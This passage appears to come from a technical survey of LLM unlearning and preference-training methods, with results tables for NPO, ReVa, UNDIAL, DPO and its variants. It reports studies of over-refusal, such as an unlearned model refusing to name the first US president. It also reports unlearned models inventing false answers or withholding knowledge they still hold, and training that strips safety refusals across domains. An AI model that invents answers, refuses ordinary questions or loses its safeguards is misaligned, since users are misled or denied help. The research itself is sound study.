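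At those positions, the target is the original distribution with the memorised token removed. If "all" were the token to forget in the four-word example, the targets for "the", "your" and "that" would be about 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14. At the other positions, the target is the original distribution. For speed, SHRED uses only the most likely tokens at each position. Training minimises the KL divergence from these targets, so SHRED is not a pure avoidance objective.

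Fixed targets also let training converge. On TOFU, utility stayed within 0.02 of its settled value over tens of thousands of extra steps. When Hu and colleagues removed the anchor by treating every position as one to forget, the trade-off between forgetting and utility worsened.

The anchor does not fully protect retained knowledge. With SHRED, the average probability of correct answers about retained TOFU authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. On the MUSE news articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.55 to 0.39, while a retrained model scored 0.55. SHRED's overall utility on TOFU still rose slightly, because answers about real authors and world facts improved. Fine-tuning on invented authors had damaged that knowledge, and two methods that used retained data left it close to its damaged level. A retain set drawn from the same fine-tuning data can therefore preserve a model's faults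 along with its knowledge.

SHRED is also limited to facts and concepts that appear in the forget text, so it isn't well suited to removing a whole field, such as hazardous biology.

Yang and colleagues' method, CALIBURN, relies on a fading push applied to each token separately. It multiplies the gradient ascent update by

w = b p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

where p is the token's current probability and b is a positive constant. With b = 1, the weight is p, so the update is the same as for penalising p itself. With b = 2, the weight is about 1.98 when p is 0.9 and 0.02 when p is 0.1.

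Without retained data, CALIBURN reduced remaining Harry Potter knowledge from 40.0 to 2.3, but MMLU accuracy fell by about eight percentage points. Adding a KL penalty on retained data recovered seven of those points and lowered remaining knowledge to zero. When Yang and colleagues replaced the full books with 132 short question-answer pairs, CALIBURN lost only about one point on MMLU without any retained data, and remaining knowledge fell to 0.7. The smaller loss may be because training pushes the model away from much less ordinary prose when the answers are short.

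## What the model says in place of the suppressed answer

A forget loss may not specify what the model should say in place of the suppressed answer, even if the loss has a lower bound, fades at the right time and leaves the rest of the model intact. In practice, the model usually gives gibberish, a made-up answer, a rewording of the same fact or a refusal.

### Gibberish, inventions, rewordings and refusals

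A model that produces gibberish has often collapsed, but not always. BLADE trains a model to be uncertain about forgotten text. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that the resulting model sometimes answers questions about a forgotten subject with gibberish, while its answers about retained subjects stay coherent.

Models unlearned with gentler losses often invent answers. One of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark has an occupational therapist for a father and a meteorologist for a mother. After Zhang and colleagues unlearned this author with NPO and a retain loss, the model described the father as a blacksmith and the mother as a midwife. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked another model unlearned with NPO for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a particular date. It answered "Fatima Al-Sabah" instead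 of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

A model retrained from scratch without data on the forgotten authors also makes up answers about them. When Yuan and colleagues tested such a model on the forget set, GPT-4o classified 74% of the model's answers as hallucinations. A benchmark that rewards similarity to a retrained model therefore rewards some made-up answers.

Failed unlearning is harder to notice when the model rewords the suppressed answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to make a model forget that an author typically writes her books in English. The unlearned model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability score for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, so the unlearning looked successful on both metrics.

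Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect, since the answers that were already likely gain the most probability and are often paraphrases. They sampled alternative answers from the original model and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. The likeliest alternatives, which were also the closest in meaning to the forgotten answer, at first gained probability under both gradient ascent and NPO. Under gradient ascent their probability later collapsed along with everything else, but under NPO they stayed likely. Spillover also matters, because "English" follows different words in the paraphrase, and training that lowers its probability in the original sentence may have only a weak effect in the new context.

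One remedy is to push the model away from its own most confident answers as well as the target answer. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, this method scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for a retrained model. It suppresses more of the unwanted answers but still doesn't specify what the model should say instead.

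Developers often want the model to give a refusal such as "I don't know" in place of the suppressed answer, but the refusals can spread to unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to prefer refusals over the answers it was meant to forget, and it then answered "I don't know that" when asked who the first president of the United States was.

Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, measured how common three of these replacements are. They unlearned invented authors from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and had another language model sort the answers that leaked nothing. Rewordings counted as leaks. The results for forgetting 10% of the authors were:

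| Method | Answers with no leak | Of these, invented | Refused | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19% | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 23% | 92% | 3% | 4% |
| Training on refusals | 17% | 39% | 42% | 18% |
| R²MU | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 99% |
| REDaCT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

R²MU pushes the model's internal representations of forgotten material towards random vectors. The resulting model leaked none of it, almost entirely because its reasoning never reached an answer. Training on refusals did surprisingly badly. Most answers still gave the facts away, so only about 7% of all answers were refusals without a leak.

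REDaCT does best, but it doesn't change the weights. A classifier watches the model's reasoning for leaks, cuts the text at the first leak and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal. The facts are still in the model, so this protects a service that the developer runs but not weights that others can download.

### Whether the replacement is honest

Researchers disagree about which replacement is best. Zhang and colleagues accept refusals when the aim is only to block unwanted content, but consider them unsatisfactory when the aim is to imitate a retrained model. Yuan and colleagues worry that people will believe plausible inventions, and that the person an invention is about may have to reveal the truth to correct it. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that obvious gibberish can be safer than a plausible falsehood, and that a developer can easily replace the gibberish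 with "I don't know" afterwards.

*Unlearners Can Lie*, a May 2026 paper by Gu, Du and colleagues, makes honesty a separate requirement. An honest unlearned model should keep its abilities and honesty on retained material, and on forgotten material it should acknowledge that it doesn't know and keep to that answer. A response counts as dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or drops a refusal when someone rephrases the question or mildly follows up. Because this definition concerns behaviour rather than intent, a model can fail without having the right answer anywhere in its weights.

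The definition also conflicts with the usual goal of unlearning, which is to imitate a model that never saw the data. The retrained model that Yuan and colleagues tested would fail to meet the definition on most questions. Developers therefore have to choose between that goal and a model that states that it lacks the information.

Gu and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, after it had unlearned hazardous biology. They put about 1,200 questions to each version and counted refusals. After each refusal, they asked whether the model was really sure it didn't know. The last column gives the share of all questions on which the model refused and then held to its refusal.

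| Method | Refused at first | Refused and held to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| BLUR, a variant of RMU | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| Entropy maximisation with a retain loss | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| RMU, then training on refusals | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU uses a random vector in much the same way as R²MU. It removes hazardous knowledge fairly well, but the model's answers almost never state that anything is missing. Entropy maximisation rarely produces statements of uncertainty either.

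Multiple-choice tests can make an unlearned model look more honest than it is. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and Llama-3-8B unlearned with NPO chose it 71.0% of the time. When they replaced that text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the model chose it 71.1% of the time. In a similar test on Zephyr, with the option's position shuffled, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected by chance.

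The models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO put nearly all their probability on a few first tokens, which is what repeated squeezing would produce. But the NPO version of Zephyr was badly damaged, and its correct answers to general questions fell from 1,591 to 53. The result is therefore a good reason to be cautious about the test, but it is weak evidence about a well-tuned NPO model.

The repair that Gu and colleagues propose, ReVa, replaces RMU's random vector with one associated with refusing. They put 20 unanswerable questions to an RMU model, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has, and averaged its internal activations just before it replied. If r is this average at a chosen layer, M is the activation on forgotten text and c is a scale, the loss is the average of

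‖M − cr‖²

This gives training a fixed target, so the loss has a minimum. Including ordinary Wikipedia text in training limits the damage to the model's other abilities. On Zephyr, unlearning reduced accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions from 64.7% to 30.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by only about one percentage point.

ReVa works only on a model that has already unlearned the hazardous knowledge. Without RMU first, accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed at 64.7% and the model refused only 2.4% of the time. Even with RMU, the refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth during a longer test with rephrased follow-up questions. ReVa also did little for multiple-choice questions, where the model still chose "I don't know" less than 10% of the time.

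The second-round figures may be too high. The follow-up was a yes-or-no question, and "yes" counted as holding to the refusal, so a model that tends to say yes would score well. The five-round test avoids this problem and is probably more reliable.

### Refusals as targets

The simplest way to specify a replacement is to pair each forget question with a refusal and train the model to give that refusal. Yuan and colleagues used 100 refusal templates, such as "I don't know". The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, so it can't diverge the way gradient ascent does. But questions about forgotten and retained people look alike, so the model learns to refuse both.

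Yuan and colleagues tested this by making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people. They used questions about 20 others as retained training data and measured utility on another 20.

| Method | Utility on other people | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Refusals with a retain loss | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| DPO towards refusals, with a retain loss | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
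| Refusals with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Entropy maximisation with a retain loss | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

MMLU scores barely changed, even when the model had become useless for questions about other people. The test is multiple-choice, so a model doesn't need to start an answer in its own words. The problem is clear on TriviaQA, which has short factual questions much like those in the forget set.

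A retain loss fails to stop refusals from replacing correct answers because it trains the model on the correct answer without specifically penalising the refusal. The loss is averaged over every word of the answer, so it can stay low even when a refusal has become more likely at the first word. The model may then start its reply with "I don't", even though it would still be nearly certain of each later word of the correct answer if given the words before it.

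Answer preservation addresses this directly. If p is the probability of the correct answer to a retained question and q is the probability of a refusal, the loss is

(1/b) log(1 + (q/p)^b)

where b is a positive constant. Its gradient raises log p and lowers log q, both with the weight 1/(1 + (p/q)^b). The weight is close to zero while the correct answer is far more likely, and grows as the refusal catches up. This is itself a push away from a bad example, but it fades and has the correct answer as an anchor.

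Answer preservation still requires enough retained data. When Yuan and colleagues made a model forget 90% of the TOFU authors in successive steps, its utility fell to nearly zero, mostly because its general knowledge declined. Adding unrelated instruction data to the shrinking retain set largely prevented the fall.

Over-refusal isn't inevitable. *Unlearning That Lasts* trains the model towards the answer "No idea" and measures refusals on 400 retained questions close to the forgotten topics, each with nine paraphrases. Only 4.2% of the answers were refusals or repeated fragments of a refusal, ranging from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions about the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes. The 400 questions came from the retained training data, so the rate may be higher for neighbouring questions that training never covered.

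Incomplete forgetting is a more serious drawback. Gu and colleagues tested refusals with answer preservation on hazardous biology. After unlearning, Llama-3-8B refused 15% of the questions, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice versions barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model had learned to withhold some answers while keeping the knowledge. The training objective allows this because it rewards refusal without measuring whether the model can still choose the right answer.

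One response is to train forgetting and refusal separately, as *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) does for models that handle images as well as text. One part of its loss suppresses the answer, another trains the model to imitate a copy of itself prompted to act ignorant, and a third protects retained data.

Leftover knowledge is also hard to measure when a model writes out its reasoning. In an audit of a DeepSeek-R1 model, Li and colleagues applied NPO only to the final answers. The memorised phrase then appeared in 60% of answers and 83% of reasoning traces. When only the reasoning contained the phrase, the answer usually just repeated the start of the question.

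Comparing the reasoning with the answer doesn't establish that the model has hidden knowledge, though it looks that way. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights, the phrase appeared in 37% of answers. In a second training run with a different random seed, the same replacement raised the rate to 100%. The reasoning therefore affects whether the phrase appears, but the gap between reasoning and answer doesn't measure how much the weights still contain.

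### Uncertainty as a target

A developer can instead train the model towards uncertainty, as BLADE does. Yuan and colleagues use a uniform distribution over the vocabulary as the target. They argue that a model with random weights would behave this way because it has never seen any data.

This target preserved more TriviaQA performance than training on refusals did, perhaps because it doesn't teach the model a phrase that fits every question. But sampling words from a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary produces gibberish. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) spreads probability only among the most likely tokens, mainly to reduce computation. This restriction should also keep the candidate words closer to normal language.

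### Self-distillation towards adjusted logits

In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025) build a training target from the model's own predictions. For each token in the text to be forgotten, they take the original model's logits, subtract a constant γ from that token's logit and apply softmax. The model then learns to reproduce the resulting distribution. Training a model on outputs from an earlier copy of itself is called self-distillation.

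In the earlier four-word example, "all", "the", "your" and "that" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If "all" is the token to forget and γ is 2, the target probabilities are 0.10, 0.53, 0.24 and 0.13. The three alternatives gain in proportion to their original probabilities, so the target has no squeezing effect.

The target also gives training a stopping point, as SHRED's fixed targets do. However, a fixed subtraction can leave well-memorised text in place, because it multiplies the token's odds by e^(−γ). With γ = 3, a token with a probability of 0.999 has a target of 0.98, so the model would still almost always write it. With γ = 10, the target is 0.04.

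Dong and colleagues tested several strengths on GPT-Neo, a small language model, using passages it had memorised from its training data. The extraction score measures how much of a passage the model reproduces. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, so higher is better.

| Method | Extraction | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.202 | 0.72 | 17 |
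| NPO, weaker setting | 0.114 | 0.69 | 27 |
| NPO, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.03 | 18 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.67 | 33 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.45 | 66 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.44 | 65 |

UNDIAL and NPO perform about equally at the weaker settings. When forgetting is more complete, UNDIAL's text gets worse, but NPO's becomes incoherent. Even with its stable target, UNDIAL nearly quadruples perplexity at γ = 10. Average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks hardly changed, which is further evidence that such tests are a poor measure of free writing.

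UNDIAL used no retained data in these tests. On the MUSE news articles, training stabilized at every learning rate and value of γ that Dong and colleagues tried, although larger values moved the model further from the reference on retained text. After four successive deletion requests, UNDIAL's score for retained knowledge was still above 0.4, while the scores for gradient ascent and NPO had fallen close to zero even when those methods used retained data.

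UNDIAL solves the problem of when to stop suppressing an answer, but it does not settle what the model should say instead. Its targets specify the next token's distribution, not the meaning of the answer. They favour whatever the second most likely word begins, whether that is a paraphrase of the suppressed answer or a false name. After that word, the model is also writing in a context that the targets never covered.

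### Unlearning refusals in one domain

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, unlearned a model's refusals instead of its knowledge. Their motive was that a suitable refusal in one setting can be unhelpful in another, such as a medical chatbot. They applied NPO to refusals in a single domain, either cybersecurity or safety, and measured how often the models refused harmful requests in seven domains. The results for Mistral-7B were:

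| Domain | Original | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned, with retained data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 70% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 41% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 57% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 40% | 17% | 26% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 18% |
| Sensitive content | 23% | 24% | 17% | 33% |

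Unlearning safety refusals affected almost every domain, while unlearning cybersecurity refusals mainly affected safety. The results were similar on Qwen-7B, where safety refusals fell from 98% to 18% and refusals also fell in cybersecurity (93% to 13%), bias (100% to 62%) and toxicity (100% to 71%). MMLU accuracy fell by only about one percentage point on Mistral and less on Qwen, so this test of general knowledge would not have revealed the change in refusals.

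Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, a term other researchers introduced for models that became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. The new evidence is narrower and shows only that the models refused less. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers reduced refusals in other domains to a similar extent, so the effect is not specific to avoidance objectives.

They attribute this to overlap between the domains inside the model. Before any unlearning, they extracted a direction for each of the two domains from the activations in an early layer of Mistral and compared it with prompts from the other domains. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, and the safety direction was similar to prompts from every domain, which matches the pattern of lost refusals. The earlier spillover formula would predict this, because a push on one input has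 the largest effect on inputs that the network treats similarly. But the evidence is only a correlation across two interventions, and some of the safety prompts may have covered the same subjects as the other tests.

Mushtaq and colleagues repaired part of the damage by adding ordinary training on retained data, which consisted of refusals from the other domains and harmless examples. On Mistral, this fully restored cybersecurity refusals, but bias refusals rose only from 40% to 57%, far below the original 97%. On Qwen, cybersecurity refusals recovered to 55% and bias refusals to 70%. The repair also required examples from the affected domains, so a developer would have to know in advance which domains those were.

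These results carry over only partly to the unlearning of harmful content. Mushtaq and colleagues removed a safeguard, so the model became more likely to comply wherever the effect spread. Unlearning hazardous biology pushes the model away from harmful answers, so a similar spread would more likely cause lost knowledge or excessive refusals in related subjects. Gu and colleagues found little sign of broader dishonesty after such unlearning. With RMU, Zephyr's score for resisting misleading examples fell only from 53 to 52, and it endorsed its own earlier answers about as often as before. This evidence is limited because neither test measures willingness to help with harmful requests. The risk is more direct when a forget set contains refusals, because the loss then pushes the model away from refusing.

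## Preference training that lowers the good answer along with the bad

Preference training gives the model a better answer to replace each bad one, which unlearning often doesn't. But the preferred answer is a weak anchor, because the loss can improve even as both answers become less likely. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which may be worse than either.

### What the DPO loss constrains

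Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises a learned reward r while a KL penalty of strength β keeps the model π close to the reference model π_ref. The exact solution to that problem gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. DPO also assumes that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The constant cancels in the difference, so for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ the loss is

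L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Suppose the reference model gives the two answers log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and β is 0.1. Two very different outcomes then have exactly the same loss:

| | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −12 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both answers fall | −20 | −40 | 20 | 0.15 |
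| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −1 | −21 | 20 | 0.15 |

In the second row, the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely, yet the loss has improved as much as in the third row.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows a similar effect in real training, using GPT-2 Medium and 100 preference pairs. Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred answers and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones, so the gap grew from 12 to 129. Developers normally train for far fewer than 1,000 epochs, but both values had already fallen substantially by epoch 100.

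### Why the rejected answer can dominate

Each DPO step pushes log π(y⁺) up and log π(y⁻) down, so DPO is not a pure avoidance objective. It multiplies both gradients by the same weight, βσ(−m), where m is the expression inside σ in the loss. The weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the gap widens, falling from 0.05 to 0.014 in the example above.

The two halves of the DPO update have equal weights but can differ in strength. At each position in an answer, the push on the token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Developers usually fine-tune the model on good answers before DPO, so many tokens in the preferred answer are already likely. A preferred token with a probability of 0.9 gets an upward push of 0.1, while a rejected token with a probability of 0.01 gets a downward push of 0.99. The preferred answer can also add only a limited amount to the gap, because its log-probability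 can't rise above zero. If it starts at −10, it can add at most 10, whereas the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the DPO loss approaches its lowest value as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, for any fixed, nonzero probability of the preferred answer. They also warn that the gradient explodes as the rejected answer's probability p shrinks, but the 1/p factor behind this cancels when the gradient is taken with respect to the logits, as it does in gradient ascent.

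The fading weight should eventually stop the push, but it depends on the gap, not on how unlikely the rejected answer has become. Zhang and colleagues, working on models that handle images, argue that it fades too slowly for moderately easy bad answers. As σ(m) rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the weight falls from 20% to 1% of its maximum, and they expect the remaining push to do harm, especially if β is large.

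The KL penalty in the original problem may not prevent this, because the DPO loss also fits a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves this. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution to the second problem cuts each dataset answer to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original probability. The KL penalty on a single answer is proportional to t log t, where t is the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and this is lowest at t = 1/e. A penalty over all answers would also count the ones that gain probability, but when it covers only the two dataset answers, probability can move to other answers without adding to the penalty.

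The proof shows that the loss allows the probabilities of both answers to fall, but it doesn't show that training will make them fall. Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. They report that the resulting method reduces the problem and performs competitively with DPO when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is trained to summarise Reddit posts.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

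Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier papers had attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred token and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over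 ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
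| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so gains for them are harmless, but the switch from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning. It occurred with IPO too, a loss that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever wider one.

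These results rule out the squeezing effect in a free table of logits as the whole explanation. In such a table, with one good and one bad token in the same context, the squeeze cancels and the good token always gains probability. The fall in the good token's probability must therefore come from the way a network links tokens to one another.

### The geometry behind displacement

A language model computes its logits as Wh, where h is the hidden embedding of the text so far and W has one row, called an unembedding, for each token. DPO on a single pair of tokens moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's row minus the rejected token's. Any other token's logit rises or falls according to how well its row lines up with that direction.

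A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the probability of "Yes" can rise. Let the first number in each row measure how negative a word is and the second how emphatic. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (−0.2, −1), which is less emphatic but also slightly less negative. Suppose "No", "Never" and "Yes" have probabilities of 0.85, 0.01 and 0.14. Adding a small multiple s of this direction to h changes their log-probabilities by about −0.05s, −1.09s and +0.35s. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "No" becomes less likely and "Yes" more likely.

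The same DPO step also changes W in a way that favours the preferred token. This effect is proportional to 1 − p₊ + p₋, where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens, so it is small when the preferred token is already near certain. Several of the models in the table started with the preferred token near certain.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S₊ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and S₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer, then

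CHES = S₊·S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

If S₊ = (2, 0), a rejected answer with S₋ = (3, 1) scores 6 − 4 = 2, and one with S₋ = (0, 3) scores 0 − 4 = −4. A higher score predicts more displacement.

The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a separate set of numbers that training can adjust directly. In a real network, the embeddings depend on shared weights, so changing one changes others. The analysis also assumes infinitely small training steps. The score adds another simplification by setting a group of coefficients, each between −2 and 2, to 1. Razin and colleagues justify this by showing that the coefficients are mostly positive in practice.

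Despite these simplifications, the score predicts displacement well. Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's CHES score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, that probability rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the answers and the similarity of their final embeddings, didn't predict displacement. The CHES score gives little indication of which answers will become more likely, so it can't separate benign displacement from catastrophic displacement.

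### Training to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested a case where the difference matters. They tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a separate reward model broke ties.

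During DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in this training rewarded helpfulness, which safety training often has to balance against refusals.

The cause appears to be that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO was therefore teaching the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability moved away from refusals and towards answers that complied. Breaking the ties at random made little difference. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, also lowered refusal rates.

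Razin and colleagues found that after they filtered the data by CHES, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. They first normalized the scores for answer length, because embeddings in current models nearly always have positive inner products, which inflates the score when the rejected answer is longer. They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

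Training on fewer pairs can't fully explain the filter's benefit, since refusals rose above their starting level. A cruder filter might have worked as well, because most of the high-scoring pairs contained two answers of the same type, and the judge's labels already showed this. Training on answers from a varied set of other models, with labels from people, also avoided the problem without any filtering. Both results suggest that the important factor is a clear difference between the two answers. Discarding 85% or more of the data to get that difference would be a serious drawback in many settings.

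### Adding a supervised term

A common remedy adds ordinary training on the preferred answer:

L = L_DPO − α log π(y⁺)

In the refusal experiment, this stopped refusal rates from falling but raised them less than filtering did.

The weight α is hard to set. DPO's upward push on the preferred answer has a weight of at most β, so with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the supervised term is at least ten times as strong, and it stays at full strength as DPO's push fades. Cho and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with these settings on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. The probability of the preferred answers rose towards 1, and the model drifted far from the reference, as it did with plain DPO. So many passes over so little data would encourage memorisation under any supervised loss, but the test shows that this anchor doesn't hold the model near its starting point.

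DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. This kept the Qwen model closer to the reference. But in a small test with four prompts and four possible answers each, DPOP barely raised the probability of some preferred answers and left too much probability on answers outside the pairs.

Preventing displacement in this way may weaken the preference signal. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that DPOP and DPO with a supervised term lose more accuracy than other methods at ranking preferred answers above rejected ones. The paper's method, which normalises the rewards, reaches similar benchmark scores.

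### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

Bounded-DPO (BDPO), which Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻)

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻), which limits how much lowering the rejected answer's probability can widen the gap. Training that keeps reducing the loss on a single pair must therefore keep π(y⁺) at or above (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁺). With λ = 0.5, the preferred answer can lose at most half its original probability. This guarantee doesn't hold for every pair in a large dataset, because training can lower the average loss while the loss rises on some pairs.

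The bound also weakens the push against the rejected answer as that answer becomes less likely. If r is the rejected answer's probability relative to the reference model, setting λ = 0.5 multiplies the push by r/(1 + r), which has the same shape as the weight in negative preference optimisation. For a 100-token answer, r falls to about 0.006 once each token has lost 5% of its probability, so the rejected half of the loss may have almost no effect from very early in training.

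Cho and colleagues tested the models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO leads in every column, but by small margins, and each result comes from one training run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a difference of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

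In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach and multiply the rejected answer's reward by a factor f slightly below one. They prove that, compared with DPO, this adds (1 − f) times a certain quantity to the preferred answer's log-probability after one step. The quantity depends on how similar the two answers' gradients are, and for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B it was positive for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The drawback is usually a smaller gap between the two answers.

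In some of those pairs, the two answers are nearly or exactly the same. In one, both are "Female." An identical pair has no effect in plain DPO because the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one cancel. A small upward push remains if f is below one, but if f is above one the remaining push is downward, and the pair trains the model to avoid an answer without a positive example. This may explain why a model that Yang and colleagues trained with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

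On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades conversations, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with DPO and did no better with any fixed f, but gradually raising f from 0.95 to 1 increased its score to 7.04. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, so the best scores partly reflect selection. The effect on likelihood was much clearer, as Llama's perplexity on the preferred answers was 4.5 with f = 0.95 and 19.0 with DPO.

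*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) compares several remedies on Pythia-410M, a small language model, using 5,000 preference pairs. The paper's method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a gate that falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the average probability of the answer's tokens drops below about 0.1. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model before preference training.

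| Method | Gap | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended supervised stage, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
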